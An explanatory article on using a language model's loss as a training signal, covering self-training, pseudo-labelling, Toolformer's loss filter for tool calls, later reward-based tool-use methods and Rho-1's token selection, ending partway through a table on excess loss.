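# A Language Model's Own Loss as a Training Signal

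## Training loss and self-training: the basic ideas

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece. Engineers train the network on an enormous body of writing, mostly web pages, by adjusting its internal numbers so that the pieces that actually come next get higher probabilities. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts. The lower the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, the higher the loss. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer at every step.

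A finished model's loss on a piece of text takes little compute to calculate, so researchers now also use it to pick the examples the model trains on next, or to reward what the model writes. If this works, a model can become more useful without people writing answers or grading them. Both the idea of a program that learns from its own judgements and the main problem with it are much older than language models.

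### Scoring a sentence

The pieces of text are called *tokens*, and most are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The usual way to build the list of tokens, described in lecture slides from the University of Washington, is to start from small units and repeatedly merge pairs that often occur together.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define the loss at one position as minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next:

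$$\text{loss}_t = -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

The *log-probability* is the loss with its sign reversed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.9.

Take the sentence "The kettle boiled dry." and some invented but plausible probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
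| The | 0.10 | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.002 | −6.21 | 6.21 |
| boiled | 0.20 | −1.61 | 1.61 |
| dry | 0.05 | −3.00 | 3.00 |
| . | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.51 |

The losses add up to 13.63, which is minus the logarithm of the whole sentence's probability (about 1.2 in a million), because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Longer texts have larger totals, so people usually quote the average per token, here 2.73. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average, here 15.3, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among fifteen equally likely tokens each time. The lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* give the two extremes. A model that puts probability 1 on every correct word has a perplexity of 1, and a model that gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of the vocabulary. Perplexities are hard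 to compare between models that split text into tokens differently.

Adding a line about making tea before the sentence might raise the probability of "kettle" to 0.10 and leave the other probabilities unchanged. The loss on "kettle" would then fall from 6.21 to 2.30, the average loss to 1.94 and the perplexity to 7.0. The drop in loss, or *loss reduction*, measures how much the added line helped the model predict the sentence.

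Scoring uses the actual preceding words in the text as context, not the model's own guesses. Even if "cat" had the highest probability after "The", the scoring procedure next measures the probability the model gives "boiled" after "The kettle". Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. During training, a procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

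### Labels a model makes for itself

The same textbook also uses "self-training" for this ordinary kind of training, because the correct answers come from the text itself. In the older, narrower sense of *self-training*, a model produces labels or text and then trains on them as if they were correct. *Bootstrapping* repeats this process, with the model from each round producing the data for the next.

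*Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the general loop. A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) trains on a small set of examples that people have labelled. It then labels the unlabelled examples on which its confidence passes a threshold. These *pseudo-labels* join the training set, a new classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the loop repeats until no unlabelled examples remain or none pass the threshold. The threshold matters because if the first classifier labelled everything at once, the next would perform just as it did. Scudder described an early version of self-training in the 1960s, with a single classifier, a fixed threshold and no allowance for wrong labels.

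Marti Hearst tried something like this on language in 1991, though the published description was two sentences long. The well-known case is Yarowsky's 1995 paper, *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, which identified the sense of an ambiguous word, for instance whether "plant" meant a factory or a living thing. Yarowsky had 7,538 unlabelled occurrences of "plant" and started with two seed words, "life" for the living sense and "manufacturing" for the factory sense. These labelled 82 occurrences as the living sense and 106 as the factory sense, leaving 7,350 unlabelled.

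The program then ranked other nearby words by how cleanly they separated the two small piles. "Animal" went with living plants, "equipment" and "employee" with factories. It applied the ranking to the remaining occurrences, moved those above a probability threshold into the piles, and ranked the words again. By the end, "plant growth" and a nearby "car" had replaced the seed words at the top of the list. Because a word hardly ever appears in both senses in the same document, the program also spread labels within a document and overturned doubtful ones.

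Over twelve words, the self-trained classifier averaged 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand labels. The comparison slightly favors self-training, because the hand-trained classifier did not use the one-sense-per-document rule. Without that rule, the best self-trained version reached 95.5%, which is still impressive for almost no human effort. But accuracy depended on the choice of seeds. For "sake" (benefit or drink), two seed words gave 59.6% accuracy, well below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common sense. Seeds from a dictionary definition gave 95.8%.

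Yarowsky's program needed a threshold and a growing pile. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, turned the same instinct into a single formula. The *entropy* of a prediction measures how spread out its probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 99 to 1 has an entropy of 0.06. Entropy is also the loss a model would expect on average if its own probabilities were true. Their training rule maximises

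$$\sum_{\text{labelled}} \log p(\text{true label}) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} H$$

so the classifier should fit the known labels and also be decisive about everything else, with λ setting how much the second part counts. Self-training, they showed, is the case λ = 1.

Grandvalet and Bengio point out that making a classifier more decisive about unlabelled examples need not improve it. Unlabelled examples carry no information about the labels unless one assumes some link between where the examples lie and which class they belong to. The usual assumption is that classes form separate clusters, so the boundary between them passes through regions with few examples. On artificial data made of two such clusters, Grandvalet and Bengio's method had an average error of 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for a classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples and 10.4% for one that had every label.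 The gain came mostly when the clusters barely overlapped.

Then they broke the assumption by drawing the true boundary through the middle of each cluster. Their method did about as well as training on the labelled examples alone, because tuning on those examples had pushed λ close to zero. A few true labels were enough to turn off the misleading signal, but without them nothing would have done so. A rival method that modelled the clusters directly, with no equivalent of λ, got steadily worse as the unlabelled data grew.

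Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought the idea to deep neural networks in about its simplest form. The method treats the class with the highest predicted probability as the true label for each unlabelled image, choosing again at every update. On handwritten digits, this cut the error from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled examples and from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100. The pseudo-labels had zero weight at the start of the training phase that used them and gained weight gradually, which is a sensible precaution when the early ones are the least reliable. Lee also pointed out that the method amounts to entropy minimization.

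### How a mistake becomes training data

All of these methods assume that a model's confident predictions tend to be right, and the threshold cannot protect against that assumption being false. A low threshold lets in bad labels. Amini and colleagues observe that a very high one relies heavily on a confidence measure that came from a small and possibly unrepresentative set of labels.

Suppose Yarowsky's collection had contained the phrase "a job for life at the plant". Because of the seed word "life", the program would label this plant as a living thing. In the next round, "job" would count as slight evidence for that sense. If enough such phrases turned up early, the program would begin to mislabel other factory sentences because they mention jobs, and each mislabeled sentence would strengthen the link between "job" and living plants. In the real run, the correct examples outweighed any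 such errors, and "job" ended up as a strong sign of a factory. The program could also remove a label if its probability dropped. Even so, Yarowsky warned that some strong clues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class", and countered this by widening the window of nearby words and randomly shifting the threshold.

It is hard to keep self-training from reinforcing a model's mistakes, because the loss does not depend on whether a pseudo-label is true. The pseudo-label is usually the class to which the model already gave the highest probability. Training on it lowers the loss by raising that probability further, so the label passes the threshold more easily in the next round.

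Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, measured the harm that confirmation bias does to image classifiers. They use the term for a network's overfitting to its own wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 true labels had an error of 11.40% on held-out images. Accuracy on the training data was high, so it did not reveal the problem. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a network's predictions less confident, cut the error to 7.16%. With 500 true labels, the error was 32.10% even with blending. A typical batch of 100 images then contained only one with a true label, so Arazo and colleagues proposed guaranteeing a minimum number of true labels in every batch.

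Wrong pseudo-labels probably do most of their harm at the start of training, when the model is least accurate. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) tracked the accuracy of pseudo-labels through training and found that after 25 iterations the process could correct the wrong ones only slightly.

### Filters and rewards

A language model writes text instead of choosing from a short list of classes, but the same loop carries over. The simplest version is *rejection sampling*: draw many outputs from the model, keep those that pass a test, and train on the ones that remain. The name comes from statistics, where John von Neumann described in 1951 how to draw from a difficult distribution by drawing from an easy one and throwing some of the draws away. If the model produces output $y$ with probability $p(y)$, the outputs that survive follow

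$$p(y \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p(y)}{P(\text{pass})}$$

for every $y$ that passes, and zero for the rest. So the filter cannot add anything the model never produces. If one answer in a hundred passes, a hundred draws yield about one training example. The quality of the result hangs on the test, which might be a comparison with a known answer, or agreement among the model's outputs, or a loss. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, for example, keep a model's call to a calculator or search engine only if the result lowers the loss on the words that follow.

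Reinforcement learning assigns a numerical reward to every sampled output, and the update raises or lowers the probability of each. Filtering instead drops the failures, so their probability falls only indirectly, because the successes gain probability and the total must remain one. A common form of the reinforcement learning update compares each reward $r$ with the average $\bar r$ of its group and moves the model's parameters in the direction $(r - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p(y)$, where $\nabla \log p(y)$ is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the output $y$. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the update raises the probability of the first two with weight 0.5 and lowers that of the other two with the same weight. Rewards can also be graded, so that a slightly better answer gets a slightly larger weight. The next samples come from the updated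 model, so errors caused by a faulty reward can compound, much as those caused by a wrong pseudo-label do.

### Outside text and the model's own output

A filter or a reward can measure the loss on two kinds of text. The first is *outside text*, which the model did not write, such as a web page or the reference answer to an exam question. In the tea example above, the kettle sentence is fixed outside text, and the added line may or may not make it easier to predict. The second kind is the model's own output. For example, a reward might be the average log-probability the model gives to an answer it has just written.

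In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction, between rewards based on the model's own certainty or agreement with itself and rewards based on unlabelled text, which exists independently of the model's state. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer.) They trace the first group back to entropy minimization and pseudo-labels, and these rewards still rely on the older methods' assumption that confidence should correlate with correctness.

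A model can lower the loss on its own output by writing more predictable text as well as by predicting better. After a few repetitions, "the the the the the" would probably have a lower loss than an ordinary sentence. The model can't do this with outside text, whose words are fixed, but the loss still doesn't measure how useful that text is for training. A model learns very little from a cookie notice, which is easy to predict, and nothing from a page of random digits, which is hard to predict. Anyone who uses the loss to choose training data or assign rewards therefore has to ask why predictability would be related to usefulness in that particular setup.

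## Toolformer: keeping tool calls that lower the loss

Language models of the early 2020s wrote fluent prose but often failed at arithmetic and could not look up recent events or today's date. A calculator, search engine or calendar would fix these problems if the model could learn when to use one. Web pages contain few examples to learn from, because people who look something up seldom write down that they did. Earlier projects either paid people to write examples of tool use or built a prompt around a single task for which the designers already knew the right tool. Schick and colleagues had the model insert tool calls into web pages itself, and kept the calls whose results lowered its loss on the words that followed. This saves labor and avoids relying on people to judge which calls are useful, since their judgement may differ from what helps a model.

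### Writing calls into web pages

Toolformer writes each tool call as text: the tool's name, its input in parentheses, an arrow and the result, all in square brackets. In the sentence "Of the 140 houses, 41 (29%) had damp", the call `[Calculator(41 / 140) → 0.29]` might be inserted just before "29". The calculator handles only the four basic operations and rounds to two decimal places. The other tools are a calendar that returns today's date, a search engine for Wikipedia, a translator into English, and Atlas, a separate language model that looks up answers to factual questions.

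Schick and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), and pages from CCNet, a cleaned-up crawl of the web. For each tool, they wrote a short instruction and two to five worked examples. GPT-J read these together with a page and, at every position, assigned a probability to opening a bracket and starting a call. They kept up to five positions per text where this probability exceeded 5%, and sampled up to five calls at each. Few pages suited the calculator or the translator, so for those two tools they dropped the 5% minimum and raised the limits to twenty positions per text and ten calls at each.

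A program then runs every call and records the result. The filter discards the calls that do not lower the loss enough, and the rest go into the page where GPT-J proposed them. This is rejection sampling with the loss as the test. Finally, GPT-J trains on the edited pages in the ordinary way, a step called fine-tuning because the model has already finished its main training. Apart from the inserted calls, the text is unchanged. When the trained model later writes an arrow, the software pauses it, runs the tool, pastes in the result and lets the model continue.

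### The filter

Suppose a call sits just before token $x_i$. Let $L(z)$ be a weighted loss on the tokens that follow, with some text $z$ placed in front of the page:

$$L(z) = -\sum_{t=0}^{4} w_t \log p(x_{i+t} \mid z, x_1, \dots, x_{i+t-1})$$

The weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each divided by 3 so that they add up to one. Tokens further on have no weight, so a call must come right before the words it helps to predict. The filter compares

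$$L^+ = L(\text{call with its result})$$

$$L^- = \min\{\,L(\text{no call}),\; L(\text{call without its result})\,\}$$

and keeps the call if $L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$. The threshold $\tau$ was 1.0 by default and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator, again because examples for these were scarce.

$L^-$ is the smaller of two losses, one with no call and one with the call but without its answer. This keeps a call from passing the filter just because its question makes the next words easier to predict. GPT-J could write such a question because it sees the whole text when it writes a call, including the words that follow. For example, it could insert "Is Coca-Cola also called Coke?" just before the word "Coke". The call would then lower the loss a lot compared with no call, but very little compared with the question alone, because the answer "yes" adds so little.

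Comparing only with the unanswered call would have the opposite fault. An unanswered call may confuse the model and raise its loss on the text that follows, and then any result that undid this increase would get credit for it. So the call with its result has to predict the text better than both the unanswered call and no call at all. This test could still let through translation calls whose input was a phrase that appeared only after the call. The model could never copy such a phrase when writing new text, so Schick and colleagues removed these calls with a separate rule.

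For the houses with damp, some invented probabilities show how the sum works. The calculator's result makes "29" much more likely and leaves the other four tokens as they were:

| Token | Weight | No call | Call without result | Call with result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.333 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| % | 0.267 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ) | 0.200 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| had | 0.133 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
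| damp | 0.067 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Weighted loss** | | 1.647 | 1.721 | 0.684 |

The unanswered call gives a slightly higher loss than no call, so $L^-$ is the no-call loss, 1.647, and the reduction is 0.96. All of the reduction comes from the first row, where the loss on "29" falls by log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and has a weight of one third. The call passes the calculator's threshold of 0.5 but would fail the default of 1.0.

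The position of the improved token matters a good deal. If "29" had been the fourth token after the call, the same improvement would have counted for 0.39, and the call would have failed both thresholds. When only the first token's probability changes, it must rise about twentyfold to reduce the loss by 1.0. If GPT-J had already given "29" a probability of 0.1, even a result that made the number certain would have reduced the loss by only 0.77. The filter therefore favors calls at places where the model would otherwise have guessed badly, which is roughly where one would want a tool.

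### Results on GPT-J

To find out whether GPT-J answered questions better after this training, Schick and colleagues compared it with two controls as well as with the original model. One control was GPT-J after plain fine-tuning on the same collection of pages without calls. The other was Toolformer with calls disabled, which they achieved by fixing the probability of starting a call at zero. They also ran GPT-3, an OpenAI model about 25 times larger. The models received instructions but no worked examples. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

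| Test | GPT-J | Plain fine-tuning | Calls disabled | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, SQuAD part (missing facts) | 17.8 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| LAMA, T-REx part (missing facts) | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
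| Web Questions | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Dateset (date questions) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Fine-tuning on web text without tool calls changed little, so the extra text does not explain the gains. Disabling the calls removed most of the gains, but some of the arithmetic improvement remained without the calculator. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on so many worked calculations improved the model's own arithmetic.

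Toolformer's lead over GPT-3 on missing facts means less than it may appear to, because it used Atlas, a system built for factual questions, for 98.1% of those statements. GPT-J only had to write a sensible question and copy the answer. On the three question-answering sets, the experimenters disabled Atlas because it would have made the task trivial, and the model used Wikipedia search almost every time. It beat the other versions of GPT-J on these sets but trailed GPT-3. The search engine often returned poor matches, and the model could not try a second query.

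Results in other languages were mixed. The model read a paragraph in English and answered a question about it written in Spanish, German, Hindi, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic. Allowing tool calls raised accuracy in all six languages, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. But fine-tuning on the web pages had lowered accuracy in several languages by more than the translator recovered. German accuracy fell from 16.5% for the original GPT-J to 13.5% for Toolformer, and Arabic accuracy fell from 8.2% to 3.7%.

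Teaching the model to call tools did not make it worse at predicting ordinary text than plain fine-tuning did. With calls disabled, Toolformer had the same perplexity as the plainly fine-tuned model, 10.5 on held-out web pages and 10.3 on Wikipedia text. (The original GPT-J had 10.6 and 9.9.) Model size mattered more, because a model's loss can show which results are useful only if the model is able to use them. When Schick and colleagues repeated the procedure with three of the tools on four smaller models from the GPT-2 family, those with 124 million and 355 million parameters did about as well without tools as with them. Tools began to help at around 775 million parameters, except for Wikipedia search, which helped even smaller models a little.

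### How often the model calls a tool

The scores above depend on a change to how the model generates text. Normally it would start a tool call only when the opening bracket was the most likely next token. Schick and colleagues made it start one whenever the bracket was among the ten most likely tokens, and allowed at most one call per question so that it could not get stuck in a loop.

Without the altered decoding, the model called a tool on 40.3% of the T-REx statements and only 8.5% of Web Questions. Accuracy on T-REx was still fairly high at 47.8%, but on Web Questions it was 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% with no calls. Nearly all of the gain on Web Questions therefore came from the altered decoding. One likely reason the model made so few calls without it is that calls are rare even in the edited pages, which have hundreds of ordinary tokens for each call, so the opening bracket is seldom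 the most likely next token.

The unforced model was somewhat selective about when it called tools. On the T-REx statements that it completed without a call, its accuracy was 44.3%, well above the 34.9% it averaged over all statements with calls disabled, so it was calling tools on the harder ones. This selectivity disappeared when the model was made to start a call whenever the bracket was among its ten most likely next tokens. The few statements then left without a call had an accuracy of 22.5%. The loss filter seems to have taught the model how to call tools better than it taught it when to call them.

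### What gets past the filter

Schick and colleagues printed ten calls with their scores and a judgement of whether each was useful. Adding the threshold for each tool shows which calls could have entered the training data:

| Call | Score | Threshold | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on a war memorial, which finds the name of its builder | 5.49 | 1.0 | yes |
| Calendar, before "March 10" | 2.11 | 1.0 | yes |
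| Question about the length of the Nile | 2.08 | 1.0 | yes |
| Calculator, 735 / 499, before "1.47" | 1.59 | 0.5 | yes |
| Search for "Fast train success" | 0.92 | 1.0 | no |
| Translation of a Portuguese heading about schools | 0.70 | 0.5 | yes |
| Calendar, before "Easter Egg Hunt" | 0.33 | 1.0 | yes |
| Calculator, 85 / 23, after "85 patients (23%)" | −0.02 | 0.5 | no |
| Calendar, before "Disneyland fiasco" | −0.41 | 1.0 | no |
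| The question "Who was last time I was with?" | −1.23 | 1.0 | no |

Ten examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but the ranking is sensible. The filter rejected the meaningless division of 85 patients by 23 because the text that followed was about something else.

The "fast train" search is odd because its result lowered the loss despite having nothing to do with the page. The page was an advertisement that began with a navigation menu and the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!" The search returned a passage about a 1971 hit single by the band April Wine, and this lowered the loss on the next words of the advertisement, "Don't wait weeks and". Perhaps a passage of ordinary prose after all the menu text made another ordinary sentence more likely. Anything that makes the next five tokens easier to predict lowers the loss, including a change of style. Comparing the result with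 an empty one cannot distinguish this effect from the benefit of relevant information, but comparing it with the result of an unrelated search probably could.

At 0.92, the call falls just below the search tool's threshold, so the default settings would have kept it out of the training data. The calculator's lower threshold would have admitted it. A stricter threshold also excludes useful calls, such as the calendar call before "Easter Egg Hunt". Schick and colleagues argue that a few useless calls may even help by teaching the model not to follow every result blindly. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

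### A small yield and no chains

The filter left very few examples for some tools. For the calculator, it kept 3,680 at a threshold of 0.5, 994 at 1.0 and 138 at 2.0, compared with 60,974 for Wikipedia search at 1.0. Even the 3,680 calculator examples came from more than a million documents, and only after hand-written rules had picked out promising ones, such as pages where one of three nearby numbers was the result of an operation on the other two. The calendar needed its own rule, which took the date from the page's web address and dropped the roughly 82% of pages whose address had no date. Nobody labelled any calls, but people still put a fair amount of knowledge about each tool into the process.

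Toolformer also never learned to use one tool's output as another's input, because it sampled the calls for each tool separately and its training pages therefore contained no such chains. One test set asked about facts that change with time, such as which team a footballer plays for. The sensible approach is to get today's date from the calendar and then ask Atlas about that date. Toolformer used the calendar for 0.2% of these questions, and the limit of one call would have prevented the second step anyway. It also didn't account for the computation a call required, and small changes in the wording of a question could determine whether it made one.

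### Later tests of usefulness filters

The Toolformer experiments don't test the filter directly, which would mean training the same model once on the calls that pass and once on an equal number chosen at random. Their controls show that the calls help, but not how much of the benefit comes from the loss filter rather than from training on any calls at all.

Some evidence suggests that selection matters, because a model can learn to call tools without learning when they help. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025), fine-tuning on tool-use examples made a model call tools much more often and lowered its accuracy on two question-answering sets and a set of school mathematics problems. Mixing in examples without tools improved accuracy on every dataset and reduced the number of calls.

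The nearest thing to a direct test is *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which collected examples of a strong model answering questions about charts, screenshots and photographs with tools that crop or enlarge the picture. A strong model can often answer correctly without the tools it calls, so a correct answer alone is weak evidence that the calls were useful. Xiang and colleagues therefore gave a smaller model each question four times with the recorded calls and results, and four times without. They kept an example only if the strong model's answer was correct and the smaller model's success rate was at least 25 percentage points higher with them, or one extra success in four.

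With the same amount of training, using both filters produced the best model. Using only the correct-answer filter lowered the benchmark score by 1.7 points, and using only the usefulness filter lowered it by 3.4. So a Toolformer-like comparison adds something to a check of the answer, but it was the weaker of the two on its own. The experiment measured success at a task instead of loss on the following text, so it doesn't show how well Toolformer's version works. It also lacked Toolformer's comparison with a call whose result is left out. Where a strong model chooses to crop an image may itself be a hint, and without that comparison, the usefulness filter can't separate the hint's benefit from the tool's.

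### Rewards for correct calls

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (October 2026), a paper on tool-calling agents, still begins its history of the field with Toolformer's loss rule. It then covers ReAct (2023), in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. This lets the model read one result before choosing the next step, so it can chain calls. Training then moved to reinforcement learning, and *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) describes the usual signal for search agents as a task reward, a program that checks answers, or another measure of task success.

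*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) rewards the calls themselves. The reward measures how closely each call matches the correct call in the training data, comparing the tool's name, the input names and the input values. Suppose the correct call asks a weather tool about Oslo on Friday. A perfect match is worth 4 points: one for the tool, one for the input names and one for each of the two values. A call that asks about Saturday gets 3. The formula $6 \times \text{points}/\text{maximum} - 3$ converts this to a reward of 1.5 on a scale from −3 to 3, and correct formatting adds 1. This reward can rank the Saturday call above a call to the wrong tool, whereas Toolformer's filter could only keep or drop it.

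Training with this reward on 4,000 examples raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model about the size of GPT-J, from 42.0% to 58.4% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a broad test of tool use. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples lowered it to 36.5%. On tasks that take several exchanges, the reward-trained model's success rate rose from 4.3% to 18.1%, which is still low. It also did slightly better on questions that need several web searches and are graded only on the final answer. But for a small Llama model, the reward did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, and both scored about 44% on the leaderboard. Qian and colleagues also tried rewarding longer reasoning, which lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2% to 33.2%.

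ToolRL needs someone or something to supply the correct calls, and Toolformer was attractive because it didn't. In *Tool-R0*, Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) use a model to supply them. Two copies of the same model train in turn. The first copy writes a request, a list of available tools and the call it treats as correct, and the second gets a ToolRL-style reward for producing that call. A program checks that the tool is on the list, that the call has every required input, and that the values appear in the request. The first copy gets the highest reward for tasks that the second gets right about half the time.

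Acikgoz and colleagues report a 92.5% relative improvement over the starting model, and better results than comparable models trained on human-supplied data. However, the "correct" calls are pseudo-labels. The program can reject a malformed call but cannot check whether a well-formed one fulfills the request. The method relies on the solver's rating of the task and the agreement among its attempts to judge that, and the solver has the same origins as the writer.

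### Measuring progress towards a known answer

The idea of crediting a tool for making text more predictable has survived within reinforcement learning, with a reference answer in place of a web page. (Others have applied it to ordinary text, to reward a model's thoughts instead of its tool calls.) Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, train a model that may search the web several times before it answers. After each search they measure the probability the model gives to the reference answer $a$, averaged over its $n$ tokens:

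$$p_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(a_j \mid \text{question, searches up to } t, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1})\right)$$

This is one divided by the answer's perplexity. The reward for search $t$ is $p_t - p_{t-1}$, so a search that raises the answer from 0.05 to 0.90 gets a reward of 0.85. A search that raises it from 0.001 to 0.05 gets only 0.049, even though it lowers the loss more (by 3.9 rather than 2.9). Toolformer's measure would favor the second search, which still leaves the answer unlikely.

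The gain is most useful when every attempt at a question fails. A reward based only on the final answer is the same for all of these attempts, so none is above the average and the model learns nothing from that question. On seven question-answering sets, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.9 with the final-answer reward alone, 52.8 with the search reward alone and 58.7 with both. A 3-billion-parameter model, which fails more often, scored 32.3, 34.4 and 47.6 respectively.

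Wang and colleagues conclude from the search-only runs that the model cannot exploit their reward. A few runs are weak evidence for that, but the reference answer does come from outside the model. In *CIGPO* (2026), a related method, runs that ended in a correct answer accumulated an average gain of 4.06, compared with 2.10 for runs that ended in a properly formatted wrong answer. The paper warns that easier questions could produce the same pattern.

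### Entropy after a call

The middle of a long task often has no reference answer, so one proposal is to measure the model's uncertainty instead. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions over the reasoning it writes after a tool result, and subtracts the average over the reasoning before the call. A negative difference means the model became more certain.

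As a test of whether the change in entropy tracks quality, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded each call as good or bad. Across mathematics and two kinds of search task, good calls by a Qwen model changed the entropy by −0.025 on average and bad calls by +0.019. For a Llama model, the figures were −0.024 and +0.011. These differences are small but in the expected direction, though the Llama model's good calls in one of the search categories left entropy almost unchanged, at +0.001.

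Li and colleagues built two rewards on this, both starting from F1, which measures how much the final answer overlaps with the reference answer. The first multiplies F1 by the share of calls that lowered entropy, and the model can raise that share by making fewer calls. The second gives each call a reward equal to F1, plus a bonus if the call lowered entropy. On five sets of mathematics and question-answering problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.9% with 1.97 calls per problem after ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers. It averaged 37.8% with 1.64 calls under the first reward and 42.4% with 3.99 under the second. These improvements are smaller than the paper's headline figures of 72% fewer calls and 22% better performance, which compare against an average of several baselines.

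The effect of training on bad calls shows this weakness. On three harder search benchmarks, before training with the reward that favors fewer calls, bad calls lowered entropy by 0.003 on average and good ones by 0.025. Afterwards, bad calls lowered it by 0.041 and good ones by 0.067. The gap between them barely changed, but the average bad call now lowered entropy more than a good one had before. The share of good calls did rise, from 14.0% to 16.4%, but much of what the model learned was to write more predictable reasoning after any call, good or bad. Toolformer avoided this problem by measuring its loss on text the model had not written. The reward's F1 factor limits the damage here, because a run whose final answer has nothing in common with the reference gets zero reward, however low its entropy.

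## Rho-1: choosing which words to train on

Toolformer adds tool calls to human text, but the loss can also help select which existing text to train on. Web pages contain menus, serial numbers, typing errors and many copies of the same legal notice, and training uses as much compute on these as on anything else. If the loss could identify the words worth learning, training would be quicker and the model might end up better. *Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) tried this one token at a time and got large gains in mathematics, though most of the gain seems to come from a second model trained on carefully chosen data.

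### What a high loss can mean

A high loss on a token may mean that the model hasn't yet learned something it could learn, such as the next step of a proof. But the token may also be random, like part of a phone number, or a mistake, like a misprinted date. Low-loss tokens include both material the model has mastered and boilerplate that was never worth much. So it isn't obvious whether to train on the high-loss tokens or the low-loss ones.

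Projects differ in which text they filter out by perplexity. CCNet, the pipeline that cleaned Toolformer's web pages, removes garbled text using perplexity under a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. *propella-1* (2026), a paper on sorting training documents, points out that such filters favor pages that resemble Wikipedia. They give good scores to fluent nonsense and bad ones to code and conversation. *SynthCoder* (2025), a project on code completion, drops the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity because the model already knows them, and the 5% with the highest because they are more likely to contain errors.

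Training on the examples with the highest loss can go badly wrong, as Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) showed in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*. They worked mostly with image classifiers. At each step, they drew a large random batch and trained on the tenth of it with the highest loss. In one experiment, they mislabelled about 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The classifier trained on high-loss images ended at 28% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on images chosen at random. With a hundred classes, the figures were 4% and 50%. The mislabelled images had the highest losses, so the classifier spent most of its training on them.

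### Subtracting a reference model's loss

Ideally one would choose the examples that most reduce the loss on held-out data, meaning data set aside from training. Testing every candidate by training on it would cost far too much, but Bayes' rule offers a shortcut. Let $D$ be the data the model has trained on so far, $H$ the held-out data and $z$ a candidate example. In slightly simplified notation,

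$$\log p(H \mid D, z) - \log p(H \mid D) = \log p(z \mid D, H) - \log p(z \mid D)$$

The left side is how much $z$ helps to predict the held-out data. The right side is how much the held-out data helps to predict $z$, and nobody has to train on $z$ to find that out. It equals the current model's loss on $z$ minus the loss of a model that has also trained on $H$. Mindermann and colleagues replace this second model with a cheaper *reference model*, often a small one, trained on $H$ alone:

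$$\text{excess loss}(z) = L_{\text{current}}(z) - L_{\text{reference}}(z)$$

They call the quantity reducible holdout loss, and the method RHO-LOSS. *Excess loss* is the name in Rho-1. Three invented tokens show what the subtraction does:

| Token | Current model's loss | Reference model's loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A digit in a phone number | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| The next step of a proof | 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
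| "of" after "in terms" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

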